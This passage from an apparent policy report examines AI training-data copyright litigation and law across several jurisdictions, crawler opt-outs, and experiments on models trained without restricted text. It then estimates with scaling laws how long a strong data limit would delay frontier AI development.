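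A separate lawsuit could harm OpenAI without settling whether training is legal. The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet accuse the company of removing titles, authors' names and copyright notices from their articles before training on them. A judge dismissed the suit in 2024 because the sites had shown no real harm, but the appeals court for New York revived it on 4 December 2026. *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (Weld, 2026) reports that the court accepted the theory that removing this information amounts to traditional copyright infringement. According to TheWrap's *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*, the sites want at least $2,500 for each of thousands of violations, and they want OpenAI to delete all copyrighted material from its training data. The deletion would affect the pace of AI much more than the money would, but the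 case now returns to the trial court, where it has barely begun.

More rulings are coming, but the litigation is slow. Music publishers are suing Anthropic in California, and the case tracker *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*, from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, listed a fair use hearing for 21 October 2026. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020 and waited six years for the appeal decision. ROSS has since gone out of business, and the courts still haven't settled the damages. The New York Times has waited almost three years for a first ruling on fair use, and whoever loses will surely appeal. This supports the critics who doubted that lawsuits could delay anything within a year.

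### Europe, Britain, Japan and India

European Union law has no general fair use exception, but a 2019 directive contains an exception for text and data mining, which means using software to find patterns in large collections of text or other data. Anyone with lawful access to a work, including a company, may copy it for this purpose unless the owner has opted out. Owners of online works have to opt out in a form that software can read. Universities and other research organisations have a separate exception that owners can't opt out of.

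The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting these objections. According to the act's introductory text, this applies wherever they trained the model. Lawmakers presumably wanted to stop companies from avoiding the opt-out by training in a more permissive country and then selling the model in Europe.

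Courts may still read the mining exception narrowly. In November 2025 a German court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters. Tobitt explains that the exception didn't apply because ChatGPT had learned song lyrics well enough to reproduce them, so training had copied the works as well as extracting information from them. If other courts agree, developers will need licences for whatever their models memorise, even if the owner never opted out. Most text would be unaffected, since models memorise mainly what they see many times, such as popular lyrics that appear all over the web.

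British law was stricter on paper when Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the developer Stability AI there. It allowed text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research, so a company training a commercial model in Britain would normally have needed a licence. But Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain. In November 2025 the judge also ruled that the model was not an illegal copy, since it didn't store Getty's pictures. Stability could therefore train abroad and offer the model to British customers. In December 2024 the government had proposed allowing commercial mining with an opt-out, much as the EU does. Musicians and writers campaigned hard against the plan, which would have weakened their legal position, though the Getty ruling makes it doubtful how much that position protected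 them.

Japan is the most permissive of these jurisdictions. Its Copyright Act allows people to use works for data analysis, and for other purposes that don't involve enjoying what the works express. This covers commercial training, and copyright owners have no general right to opt out. The exception doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. For example, a company that copied a database sold specifically for data analysis would probably break the law.

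In India, the news agency ANI is suing OpenAI. On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused ANI temporary relief, so OpenAI can carry on while the case continues. But the court rejected OpenAI's argument that it couldn't hear the case because the company's servers are abroad. According to Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026), the court feared that companies could otherwise escape Indian copyright law just by moving their servers. If courts elsewhere take this view, keeping servers abroad will protect companies less than it protected Stability in Britain.

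### How a website tells a crawler to stay out

An opt-out works only if developers obey it. A crawler, the program that downloads web pages, is supposed to read a site's robots.txt file first. One line in the file names a crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and the next line gives the parts of the site it should avoid, with a single slash meaning the whole site.

A robots.txt file is only a request, and a crawler that ignores it still receives the pages. The site's owner also has to know each crawler's name to block it, so a company that launches a new one can collect the site until the owner notices. The file doesn't affect copies that were already made, so a newspaper that blocked every AI crawler today would still have years of articles in the Common Crawl archive.

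Websites quickly began to block AI crawlers once chatbots became popular. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined robots.txt files and terms of service on the websites behind several widely used training collections, and found that restrictions on AI crawlers rose sharply between 2023 and 2024, especially on large, actively maintained sites. These sites supply much of the best new text, so a count of all blocked pages would understate the loss to developers. The paper also found that many sites had contradictory rules, for instance forbidding AI use in their terms of service but allowing it in robots.txt. A developer who obeys only robots.txt will collect pages from sites whose terms forbid AI use.

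Compliance seems to be patchy. *Scrapers Selectively Respect Robots.txt Directives* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the robots.txt rules on Duke University's websites and tracked how crawlers responded. Crawlers were less likely to obey stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. One university's websites may not be typical, and a crawler that hides its identity is hard to attribute. AI search crawlers fetch pages mainly to answer users' questions, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the collection of pretraining text. Outsiders also have little way to check what OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own crawling.

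In the United States, robots.txt also has less legal force than in Europe. If training is fair use, a developer doesn't need the owner's permission, so the owner's refusal makes little difference under copyright law. Owners who expect to lose in court have good reason to put their work behind a password or a paywall instead. The Wikimedia Foundation thinks a ruling that gave AI companies a blanket right to use everything would lead publishers to restrict access to more of their work, leaving volunteers with fewer sources for Wikipedia. A very permissive law could therefore reduce the supply of new text for training, though much more slowly than a licence requirement would.

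### What people think about consent

Most people surveyed on the subject want stricter rules than these. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked whether companies should be allowed to train AI on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Of 212 members of the public, 4 percent were in favour and 90 percent against. Of 76 people who work on AI in academia or industry, 31 percent were in favour and 64 percent against.

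Practitioners opposed training without consent by about two to one, even though they may have reasons to support it. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners know how slow and expensive it is to find owners and get their permission, and that they may gain personally from faster progress, since many have well-paid jobs that depend on it.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. Loakman and Lin collected the answers in 2025 through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people exchange surveys. Most respondents were European, more than half were born between 1981 and 1996, and 30 percent of the public group worked in technology. People who care about AI and art were probably more likely to reply. But only a very large bias could have produced a figure of 4 percent in favour if the true figure were a majority.

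Explicit consent means a licence or something very similar, so these respondents supported a large part of a strong limit. But the question didn't mention any downsides, and some respondents might change their minds if they expected a worse chatbot or thought companies in other countries would ignore the rule.

### Where this leaves the law

The imagined company with 10 trillion tokens shows roughly how much current rules restrict training data. In Japan it could use nearly all of its text. In the United States it would have to remove its pirated books, leaving 9.5 trillion tokens, though it could buy and scan many of the same books. In the EU it would also have to respect opt-outs, leaving 8.5 trillion. Only a licence requirement would cut the total to 2 trillion, and none of these three jurisdictions has one for training in general.

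The New York case could change that for the United States without any new law. If the higher courts eventually decided that training isn't fair use, American developers would move from the 9.5 trillion tokens to the 2 trillion, though in practice they might keep more. Someone who publishes a work in the United States generally has to register it with the Copyright Office before suing over it, and hardly anyone registers a forum post or a recipe blog. The greatest legal risk would come from newspapers, book publishers and record companies, which register their works and can pay for lawyers. Developers might license or remove that material and keep using the rest of the web despite the remaining risk of lawsuits.

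## How much worse are models trained without the restricted text?

On standard tests, a small model trained without the websites that have opted out does about as well as one trained on everything. Models trained only on open-licence text can match 2023 models that had the same amount of training, doing better at programming and worse at everyday common sense. All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. Small models learn so little detail that the results could understate how much a larger model would lose.

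### Leaving out the websites that object

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured the data compliance gap, which is the difference in performance between a model trained on everything and one trained without the sites that opted out. Both models must have the same design, size and amount of training, so that only the text differs.

Fan and colleagues used text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages drawn from Common Crawl. Common Crawl keeps the pages it collected before a site began blocking AI crawlers, so they checked each site's robots.txt file as of January 2025 and removed every page it closed to AI crawlers. This cut 8 percent of the tokens. Many of the removed pages came from news, science and health sites. Personal blogs made up a slightly larger share of the remaining text than before.

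The most direct way to measure the gap is to train one model from scratch with the restricted text and another without it. Fan and colleagues trained such models with 1.5 billion parameters (weights, the usual measure of a model's size) on 100 billion tokens each. Over ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on all the data averaged 42.5 percent, and the model trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8 percent.

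Removing text probably didn't help. The filtered model's overall lead comes entirely from Winogrande, a test of which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. It scored 57.5 percent there, against 52.2 for the model trained on all the data and 50 for guessing. On the other nine tests, the model trained on all the data leads by 41.4 to 41.1. Either difference could be luck. Both models scored about 20 percent on a common-sense quiz with five possible answers per question, which is no better than guessing, so that quiz can't show whether the missing text made the filtered model worse.

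Fan and colleagues also tested what would happen if every news publisher opted out. They removed the remaining text from a list of 1,158 publishers, which cut about another 4 percent of the tokens. The paper gives the resulting model's average score as 42.6, but the ten scores it prints average 42.75, the same as for the model that kept the remaining news. The model without news also did no worse on questions about political claims and about facts that change over time, where newspapers ought to matter most.

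One reason is that a publisher's robots.txt file covers only the publisher's own copy. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 words with a page from the New York Times. Leaving out the opted-out sites reduced the share of such documents from 0.354 to 0.267 percent, so about three-quarters of the overlap remained. Some of it was articles that people had copied onto personal blogs, which don't block crawlers. The health news site Medical Xpress does block crawlers, but it often reposts articles from universities and news agencies that are available elsewhere. Even when nobody copies an article, other sites usually report the same events.

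A licence requirement would remove many of these copies, because a blogger who pastes in a newspaper article has no right to license it. It wouldn't remove the facts, since copyright doesn't cover them and anyone can restate them. Republishing therefore reduces the loss from opt-outs more than it would reduce the loss from a strong limit.

The model without the opted-out sites was, however, worse at facts that appear in tables and lists, and at rejecting false claims that people had written to fool language models. Fan and colleagues suspect that science and medical sites supply many of the tables, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims.

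### Adding the missing text at the end

Training from scratch is expensive, so Fan and colleagues also tried a cheaper method. They trained a model on the permitted text until the final phase of training, when the training algorithm makes smaller and smaller changes to the weights and developers often bring in their best text. They then ran that phase several times from the same starting point. One run used only permitted text, and the others each added back the excluded sites for one subject (news, medicine, or maths and science). For each subject, the difference in score between the model trained with those sites and the model trained without them approximates the data compliance gap.

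Only the medical text had a clear effect. In the longer of two runs, which used 1.7 trillion tokens, adding it raised the score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding news, or maths and science, changed the PubMedQA score by no more than 0.2 points. But in the shorter run, which used 100 billion tokens, the medical text slightly lowered the PubMedQA score, from 57.4 to 57.0, which makes the gain less certain. The excluded medical sites held about 10 billion tokens and the news sites about 1 billion, which may be why only the medical text made a visible difference.

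If the gain is real, a company under a licence requirement could benefit from training mostly on free text and then paying for a modest amount of specialist text at the end of the run. It would need contracts with a few dozen publishers of medical research, which is much easier than finding the owners of three billion web pages.

### What a small model can't reveal

Fan and colleagues used another AI model to draft 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts from New York Times articles. The model trained on everything answered 28.9 percent correctly, and the model trained without the opted-out sites answered 27.5 percent correctly. Each question had four options, so random guessing would average 25 percent, and with 1,000 questions a gap of 1.4 points could easily be chance. GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI, answered 89.8 percent correctly without seeing the articles.

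The small models had learned almost none of these facts even when the articles were in their training text, so leaving the articles out couldn't make much difference here. A larger model retains more of its training text and could lose more when some of it is left out. Fan and colleagues say the gap at larger sizes is an open question. They also couldn't properly test mathematics and science, because models this small can't reason well enough.

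Apertus, a Swiss model whose team includes several researchers from the Fan study, is much closer to a commercial size. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The team applied the opt-outs of January 2025 even to older copies of the web, and removed fine-tuning data whose licence didn't permit the use. The team reports that Apertus is the strongest fully open model of its size on multilingual tests, and that it beats some models whose developers keep their training data secret.

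The Apertus team honoured opt-outs and still had enough text for a very long training run. But we can't tell how much the opt-outs reduced the model's performance, because the team didn't train a second 70-billion-parameter model with the opted-out text included. The training data would also break a strong limit requiring explicit permission, since the team assumed it could use text from sites that hadn't opted out.

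The Apertus team also used the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of prediction during training so that the model can't learn a passage word for word. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the model couldn't recite passages even after seeing them 128 times, and that it maintained its performance on other tasks. If more courts follow the German ruling on memorised song lyrics, developers could use this method to avoid needing some licences while still training on the text.

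### Three collections of open-licence text

A strong limit would remove most of a developer's text, so results from removing 8 percent of the tokens are weak evidence of its effects. The best available evidence on the strictest version of the limit comes from several groups that have tried to build models from open-licence text alone.

For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of English text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, Wikipedia and computer code. They rejected works marked "non-commercial". They also left out some well-known collections because people often repost others' work under licences they have no right to grant. Removing duplicates and poor-quality text left 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens.

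The Common Pile most lacks ordinary web pages. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 editions of Common Crawl for pages with an open licence, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand. Filtering left about 15 billion tokens. Olmo 3 was trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens of web pages, 300 times as many. Smaller sites surely have more open-licence pages, but these seem very unlikely to close a gap that large.

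Common Corpus (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) is larger and covers many languages. It contains about 2 trillion tokens from government records, scientific papers, code, and out-of-copyright books and newspapers. Very little of this text appears in the usual web collections, so it would also be useful to a developer who faced no restrictions.

*The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) applied a stricter standard. It excluded even Wikipedia, because the licence requires anyone who reuses an article to credit it and to share adapted versions on the same terms, and a model has no practical way to credit the sources of each answer. The remaining text is mostly governmental, legal and financial, and 72 percent of KL3M's 1.35 trillion tokens come from documents that companies filed with the US financial regulator. Bommarito and colleagues also say that Common Corpus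 contains a significant amount of copyrighted or restrictively licensed material.

A law that allowed only open-licence text would therefore need to define the term carefully. Users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, publish their answers under an open licence, and those answers supplied 13 percent of the training text for the models that Kandpal and colleagues built. But stackexchange.com blocks AI crawlers, so Fan and colleagues removed it from their collection. A rule that required both an open licence and respect for opt-outs might leave less text than either collection suggests.

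### The same training on different text

Kandpal and colleagues compared the collections by training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. They included three collections compiled without regard to licences. FineWeb is carefully filtered web text, OSCAR is lightly filtered web text, and the Pile is an older mixture of 22 sources.

| Training text | Aims to be open-licence? | MMLU (exam questions) | HellaSwag (everyday events) | PIQA (practical tasks) | Average of seven tests |
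|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | No | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 42.4 |
| OSCAR | No | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 39.4 |
| Common Pile | Yes | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 39.2 |
| The Pile | No | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 38.0 |
| Common Corpus | Yes | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 35.7 |
| KL3M | Yes | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 34.2 |

The averages here come from the seven scores the paper lists for each model. The paper's own averages are 1.3 to 2 points higher and don't match those scores, but they rank the collections the same way.

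Models trained on the best open-licence text score about 3 points lower than models trained on the best unrestricted text. The loss is almost entirely in everyday knowledge, which is tested by HellaSwag (choosing the sentence that best continues a description of an ordinary activity) and PIQA (knowing how to do practical things around the house). On MMLU, the model trained on the Common Pile scores slightly higher than the one trained on FineWeb, though models this small score only a little above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Kandpal and colleagues point out that personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sport help with HellaSwag, and that the Common Pile has little of it.

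KL3M is 5 points behind the Common Pile, a bigger gap than the one between the Common Pile and FineWeb. So how strictly a law defines an open licence could matter more than whether it requires one. Common Corpus was at a disadvantage because the tests are in English and much of its text isn't.

This is the fairest comparison available, since only the text differs. It measures whether open-licence text is good enough, but a frontier company would also worry about whether there is enough of it. The experiment doesn't test that, because every model was trained on 28 billion tokens and all of the collections hold far more.

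### Comma and the models of 2023

Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They compared the Comma models with others of the same size and amount of training, including the first two generations of Meta's Llama, both from 2023. They also included Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model trained on 36 trillion tokens. HumanEval tests how well a model writes short programs, and a problem counts as solved here if any of ten attempts works.

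| | Llama 1 | Comma 1T | Llama 2 | Comma 2T | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 36 trillion |
| HumanEval | 19.9 | 36.5 | 26.1 | 44.2 | 94.5 |
| MMLU | 34.8 | 42.4 | 45.8 | 49.8 | 77.0 |
| HellaSwag | 76.2 | 62.6 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 77.0 |
| PIQA | 77.2 | 70.8 | 76.7 | 72.5 | 78.2 |
| Average of 11 tests | 53.4 | 54.7 | 55.8 | 57.4 | 71.3 |

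Both Comma models beat the matching Llama on average, but only because of two programming tests. Without them, Llama 1 leads by 59.9 to 58.9 and Llama 2 by 62.1 to 60.6. The comparison also favors Comma because Kandpal and colleagues could use filtering and training methods developed since 2023, which probably made up for some of what Comma lost by training without the restricted text.

This pattern is discouraging for anyone who wants to slow down dangerous AI. Programmers have published a great deal of code under open licences, and many scientists publish their papers the same way, so a rule that allows only openly licensed text leaves developers with much of the text that teaches models programming and science. It removes the blogs and hobby sites that teach them about cooking and football. Barnett's argument that copyright rules are badly targeted may therefore apply to language models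 as well as image generators, at least for models of this size.

Comma scores far below Qwen3, however, trailing by 14 points on average and by 50 on HumanEval. It is impossible to say how much of this gap comes from the amount of text, because Qwen3's developers also had newer methods and no restriction on their sources. But a developer limited to the Common Pile couldn't copy Qwen3's approach, because training on 36 trillion tokens would mean going through the whole collection nearly 80 times.

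The 2-trillion-token Comma model gives some idea of the effect of repeating data. Kandpal and colleagues had already repeated their better sources six times for the smaller run. For the larger run they went through the same mixture twice, so the model read some sources up to 16 times. Its average score was 2.7 points higher than the smaller model's and its MMLU score was 7.4 points higher, but its score on a set of difficult school science questions fell from 52.8 to 45.8. The team thinks a mixture designed for 2 trillion tokens would have done better, so open-licence text could probably produce a better model than this one. The supply of such text is also growing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

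One of the tests, HellaSwag, can hardly distinguish a good model from a mediocre one. Qwen3 scored less than one point higher on it than Llama 1, despite having 36 times as much training text. None of the 11 tests includes hours-long software projects or research, which are what the leading companies now compete on and what matters most for safety. Open-licence text could be better or worse for those tasks than it is for short questions.

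Langlais and colleagues trained their own models on Common Corpus, and the results are harder to interpret. Their 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 79.7 percent on a multilingual grammar test, almost the same as the 79.9 percent scored by Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size. On a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, it scored 52.6 percent and Gemma scored 59.4, while guessing would score 50. An older Allen Institute model, trained mostly on English web text, scored almost 10 points lower than the Common Corpus model on the grammar test and about 1 point lower on the story test. Langlais and colleagues consider Common Corpus large enough only for small models.

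### What books and newspapers are worth

Courts may require licences for some kinds of work and not others, so it would help to know which kinds a model needs. The most thorough attempt to find out was in Norway, where publishers had asked to be paid for the use of their works and the Ministry of Culture wanted evidence before designing a payment scheme. The National Library holds digital copies of nearly all books in Norwegian and about 85 percent of the newspapers, and the copyright owners agreed to the experiment.

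de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, compared models trained on 40 billion words of freely available text with models trained on 82 billion words, which included the publishers' books and newspapers. They then took the model without the publishers' works and continued its training on nine different selections, such as only newspapers, only fiction or only translated books. In total they trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each and gave them 28 tasks in Norwegian.

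Books and newspapers together tended to make the models better, while fiction seemed to make them worse. The improvement doesn't come entirely from the publishers' works, because de la Rosa and colleagues also added more foreign text to keep the balance of languages the same. The publishers' works account for only 26 billion of the 42 billion extra words. The result for fiction may depend on the tasks, which tested skills such as translation, summarising and answering factual questions but not writing stories.

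If fiction adds little to model performance, novelists have less power to slow AI progress than their prominence in the lawsuits suggests. Judge Chhabria's theory of market dilution protects novels better than it protects technical writing, so a ruling based on it could cost developers a lot of money while removing the books that are least useful for training.

Newspapers improved the Norwegian models, but removing them made almost no difference to the English models that Fan and colleagues trained. The two results are probably compatible, because English has so many websites that another one has usually reported the same story, while a language with about five million speakers has far fewer copies of anything. The Norwegian newspapers alone came to 9 billion words, compared with only 40 billion in the freely available collection. A licence requirement would therefore do more damage to models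 for small languages than to frontier models, which learn mostly from English.

Pirated books are the hardest source to evaluate, because the companies that used them have little reason to publish the results. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, looked for signs that OpenAI had trained on 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media, whose founder co-wrote the paper. They showed GPT-4o a paywalled paragraph and three paraphrases written by another model, and asked it to pick the original. They then compared how well it did on books published before its training data ended with how well it did on books published later.

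GPT-4o did better on the older book in 82 percent of random pairs of one older and one newer book. A model that had seen neither book would do so about 50 percent of the time. The figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, was 54 percent. All of the books were available in the pirate library LibGen, although OpenAI could have got the text elsewhere. Rosenblat and colleagues call the GPT-4o result preliminary because it rests on only 24 books and has a plausible range of 60 to 96 percent.

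A model can recognise a book without having been improved by it. A company that can download millions of books for free will take them even if it expects only a small benefit. Anthropic's decision to buy and scan printed books is stronger evidence that books are valuable, because the company had to pay for each one. But outsiders can't tell from that decision how much worse Claude would be without the books.

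## How long would a strong limit delay the frontier?

If a strong limit cut a developer's pretraining data from 20 trillion tokens to 1.5 trillion, the developer would fall one to three months behind. A cut to 0.15 trillion would put it one to two years behind. These figures come from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many small training runs. They cover pretraining only, and they assume that the developer repeats its remaining text and finds no substitute for what it lost.

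### Loss, size and text

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the tokens that actually come next. A loss of 1.95 is equivalent to always choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to their final losses:

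loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- **E** is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text completely.
- **N** is the number of parameters. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, with A setting how large this loss is and a setting how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- **D** is the number of training tokens. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, and B and b work in the same way.

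Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which was four times its size and was trained with the same compute on much less text.

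But the constants in the 2022 paper were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original charts and refitted the formula. The 2022 constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the paper's own advice, while the new ones imply about 20. One of the original authors confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published paper made the fit worse still.

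For a run on 20 trillion tokens, the correction lowers the estimated extra loss from limited text from 0.067 with the 2022 constants to 0.028. A developer with that much text therefore has less to gain from additional text than the original paper suggested.

### Reading the same text again

A developer that runs short of text can train on it several times. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how much this helps by training more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their largest model, trained four times on 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5 percent higher than an identical model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens. They also found no significant difference on other tests for up to about four passes.

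Each further pass adds less, because the model has already learned much of what the text can teach it. Muennighoff and colleagues describe this with a formula for effective text, D′, which is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful:

D′ = U + U × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r/15.4))

Here U is the number of unique tokens and r is the number of repeats after the first pass. If a developer trains on 1 trillion unique tokens four times, r is 3 and D′ is 3.7 trillion, which is almost as good as training on 4 trillion unique tokens. But D′ cannot exceed 16.4 times U, however long training continues.

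A second correction applies when a model is too large for its text. Under the same fit, each trillion unique tokens can make full use of about 51 billion parameters. Parameters beyond that number lose value in the same way as repeated text, with a constant of 5.3 in place of 15.4, so the effective size, N′, cannot exceed 6.3 times the number that the text supports.

### Two cases worked through

Suppose a developer planned to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, using each token once. This is 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers overtrain models deliberately, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Now suppose a strong limit leaves 1.5 trillion usable tokens, and the developer repeats them to train a model of the same size on 20 trillion tokens in total.

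The calculation uses the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted: E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488, and both exponents = 0.35266. E is the same with or without the limit, so only the loss above E matters.

1. **No limit.** The size term is 521/(200 billion)^0.35266, or 0.0539. The text term is 1,488/(20 trillion)^0.35266, or 0.0303. Together they come to 0.0842.
2. **Effective text.** The developer reads 1.5 trillion tokens 13.3 times, so r is 12.3 and D′ is 14.2 trillion.
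3. **Effective size.** The text supports 76.5 billion parameters and the model has 200 billion, which gives an N′ of 183 billion.
4. **New loss.** With these values the size term is 0.0556 and the text term is 0.0342. The total is 0.0898, or 6.6 percent more than without the limit.
5. **Equivalent compute.** If an unrestricted developer had k times less compute and cut size and text equally, each would shrink by the square root of k. The loss above E would then rise by a factor of k^0.176. Setting this equal to 1.066 gives a k of 1.44.

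So the limit does as much damage as taking away about 30 percent of the developer's compute.

If only 0.15 trillion tokens remain, the developer has to train on them 133 times. D′ is then 2.5 trillion and N′ is 48 billion. The loss above E rises 81 percent, to 0.1527, and k is 29. About half of the damage comes from parameters that can't be put to use with so little text. The total loss rises only from 1.95 to 2.02, but the last small improvements in loss take an extremely large amount of compute.

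Other constants give similar results. The table keeps the same D′ and N′ and changes only the formula for loss.

| Constants | A | a | B | b | Compute lost, 1.5 trillion left | Compute lost, 0.15 trillion left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | 1.5 times | 33 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | 1.4 times | 29 times |
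| Muennighoff and colleagues | 521 | 0.353 | 1,488 | 0.353 | 1.4 times | 29 times |

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried a slightly different formula for repetition, which fits their runs a little better. It gives 1.6 and 35 times.

### From compute to months

If a limit effectively cuts a developer's compute by a factor of 29, the developer produces the model that unrestricted developers would have produced when they had 29 times less compute. The delay is the time unrestricted developers needed to increase their compute 29-fold. If the limit cuts effective compute by a factor of k and unrestricted compute grows by a factor of g each year, the delay in months is 12 × ln(k)/ln(g), where ln is the natural logarithm.

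The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute at about fivefold a year. Better algorithms multiply this growth, but nobody knows precisely by how much. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of 2.5 times a year, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 6.3. The table uses 3 as a middle value and 6 as a high one, so effective compute grows 15-fold or 30-fold a year.

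| Usable text | Passes | Compute lost | Delay, compute growth only | Delay, algorithms 3 times a year | Delay, algorithms 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 4 | 1.05 times | 0.4 months | 0.2 months | 0.2 months |
| 1.5 trillion | 13 | 1.4 times | 2.7 months | 1.6 months | 1.3 months |
| 0.46 trillion | 43 | 4.2 times | 11 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 0.15 trillion | 133 | 29 times | 25 months | 15 months | 12 months |

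The middle delay column is probably the most realistic. The 0.46 trillion row matches the size of the Common Pile, the English open-licence collection.

Losing three-quarters of the text delays the frontier by about a week, and losing more than nine-tenths delays it by only a couple of months. Beyond that, the delay grows quickly because the developer has already gained most of the benefit of training on the same text repeatedly. A legislature that wanted a long delay would therefore have to remove nearly all the text, and a small error in its estimate of how much remained would greatly change the length of the delay.

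### A delay that grows

These figures compare models trained today. If the usable text stayed at 1.5 trillion tokens while compute kept growing fivefold a year, the restricted developer would fall further behind. The compute lost would rise from a factor of 1.4 now to 2.7 after one year and 8 after two, when the delay would be 7 to 16 months. By then the unrestricted developer would be training a trillion-parameter model on 100 trillion tokens, and the restricted developer would be training on the same text 67 times.

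This growing delay is more plausible under an open-licence rule than under a licence requirement, which would let the company buy more text.

With 1.5 trillion tokens, the restricted developer can match the original 200-billion-parameter model by making both its model and its training run 30 percent larger, which takes 1.7 times the compute, or about four months of growth in compute. With less than about 0.8 trillion tokens, no amount of compute is enough to match that model under the repetition formula, because both D′ and N′ have reached their ceilings. The developer then has to find more text or a better way of learning from what it has.

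### Better ways to use scarce text

Researchers have mostly developed training methods while text was plentiful and compute was scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studied the opposite case, using only 200 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount, with no limit on compute.

The usual method failed when the text was repeated too often or the model was too large. The model began to memorise its training text, and its loss on new text rose. The formula from Muennighoff and colleagues doesn't allow for this, because under it an extra pass over the text can be useless but never harmful. They knew of the problem and left out runs in which more training had made the model worse. A developer that simply trained on the same 0.15 trillion tokens 133 times would probably do worse than the calculation suggests.

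But Kim and colleagues largely fixed the problem with two old techniques. The first was weight decay, which discourages memorisation by pulling every weight slightly towards zero during training. Their largest models did best with about 30 times the standard amount. With this stronger weight decay, performance kept improving as models grew, even at 140 times the number of parameters the Chinchilla rule recommends for that amount of text. The second technique was to train several models separately and average their predictions, which helps because each model learns somewhat different patterns from the same text.

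They estimated that, with unlimited compute, the two techniques together could reach a loss for which the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text. The best combination they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the usual method with 3.75 times as much text. Running five models takes five times as much compute as running one, but a single small model trained on the output of eight kept 83 percent of the gain.

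Kim and colleagues also tried some of these methods on an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, to improve its mathematics. They trained eight copies repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text and combined the copies' predictions. The combined predictions averaged 40.6 percent on three tests, compared with 39.2 percent for one copy trained in the usual way on all 73 billion tokens.

If a fivefold gain carried over to the frontier, it would remove most of the delay in the harsher case. The 0.15 trillion tokens would be equivalent to about 0.78 trillion, the compute lost would fall from a factor of 29 to about 2.3, and the delay would drop to between three and six months. The extra compute that these methods need would offset some of that reduction.

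It is very uncertain whether the gain would hold at 0.15 trillion tokens, because Kim and colleagues tested only up to 1.6 billion, almost a hundred times fewer. Their fitted curves predict that the gain persists with more text, but they call this analysis preliminary. Still, researchers had little reason to work on learning from scarce text while the web seemed endless. A strong limit would give every large laboratory a reason to do so, so the repetition formula probably underestimates what a restricted developer could do.

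### The year or two that Amodei asked for

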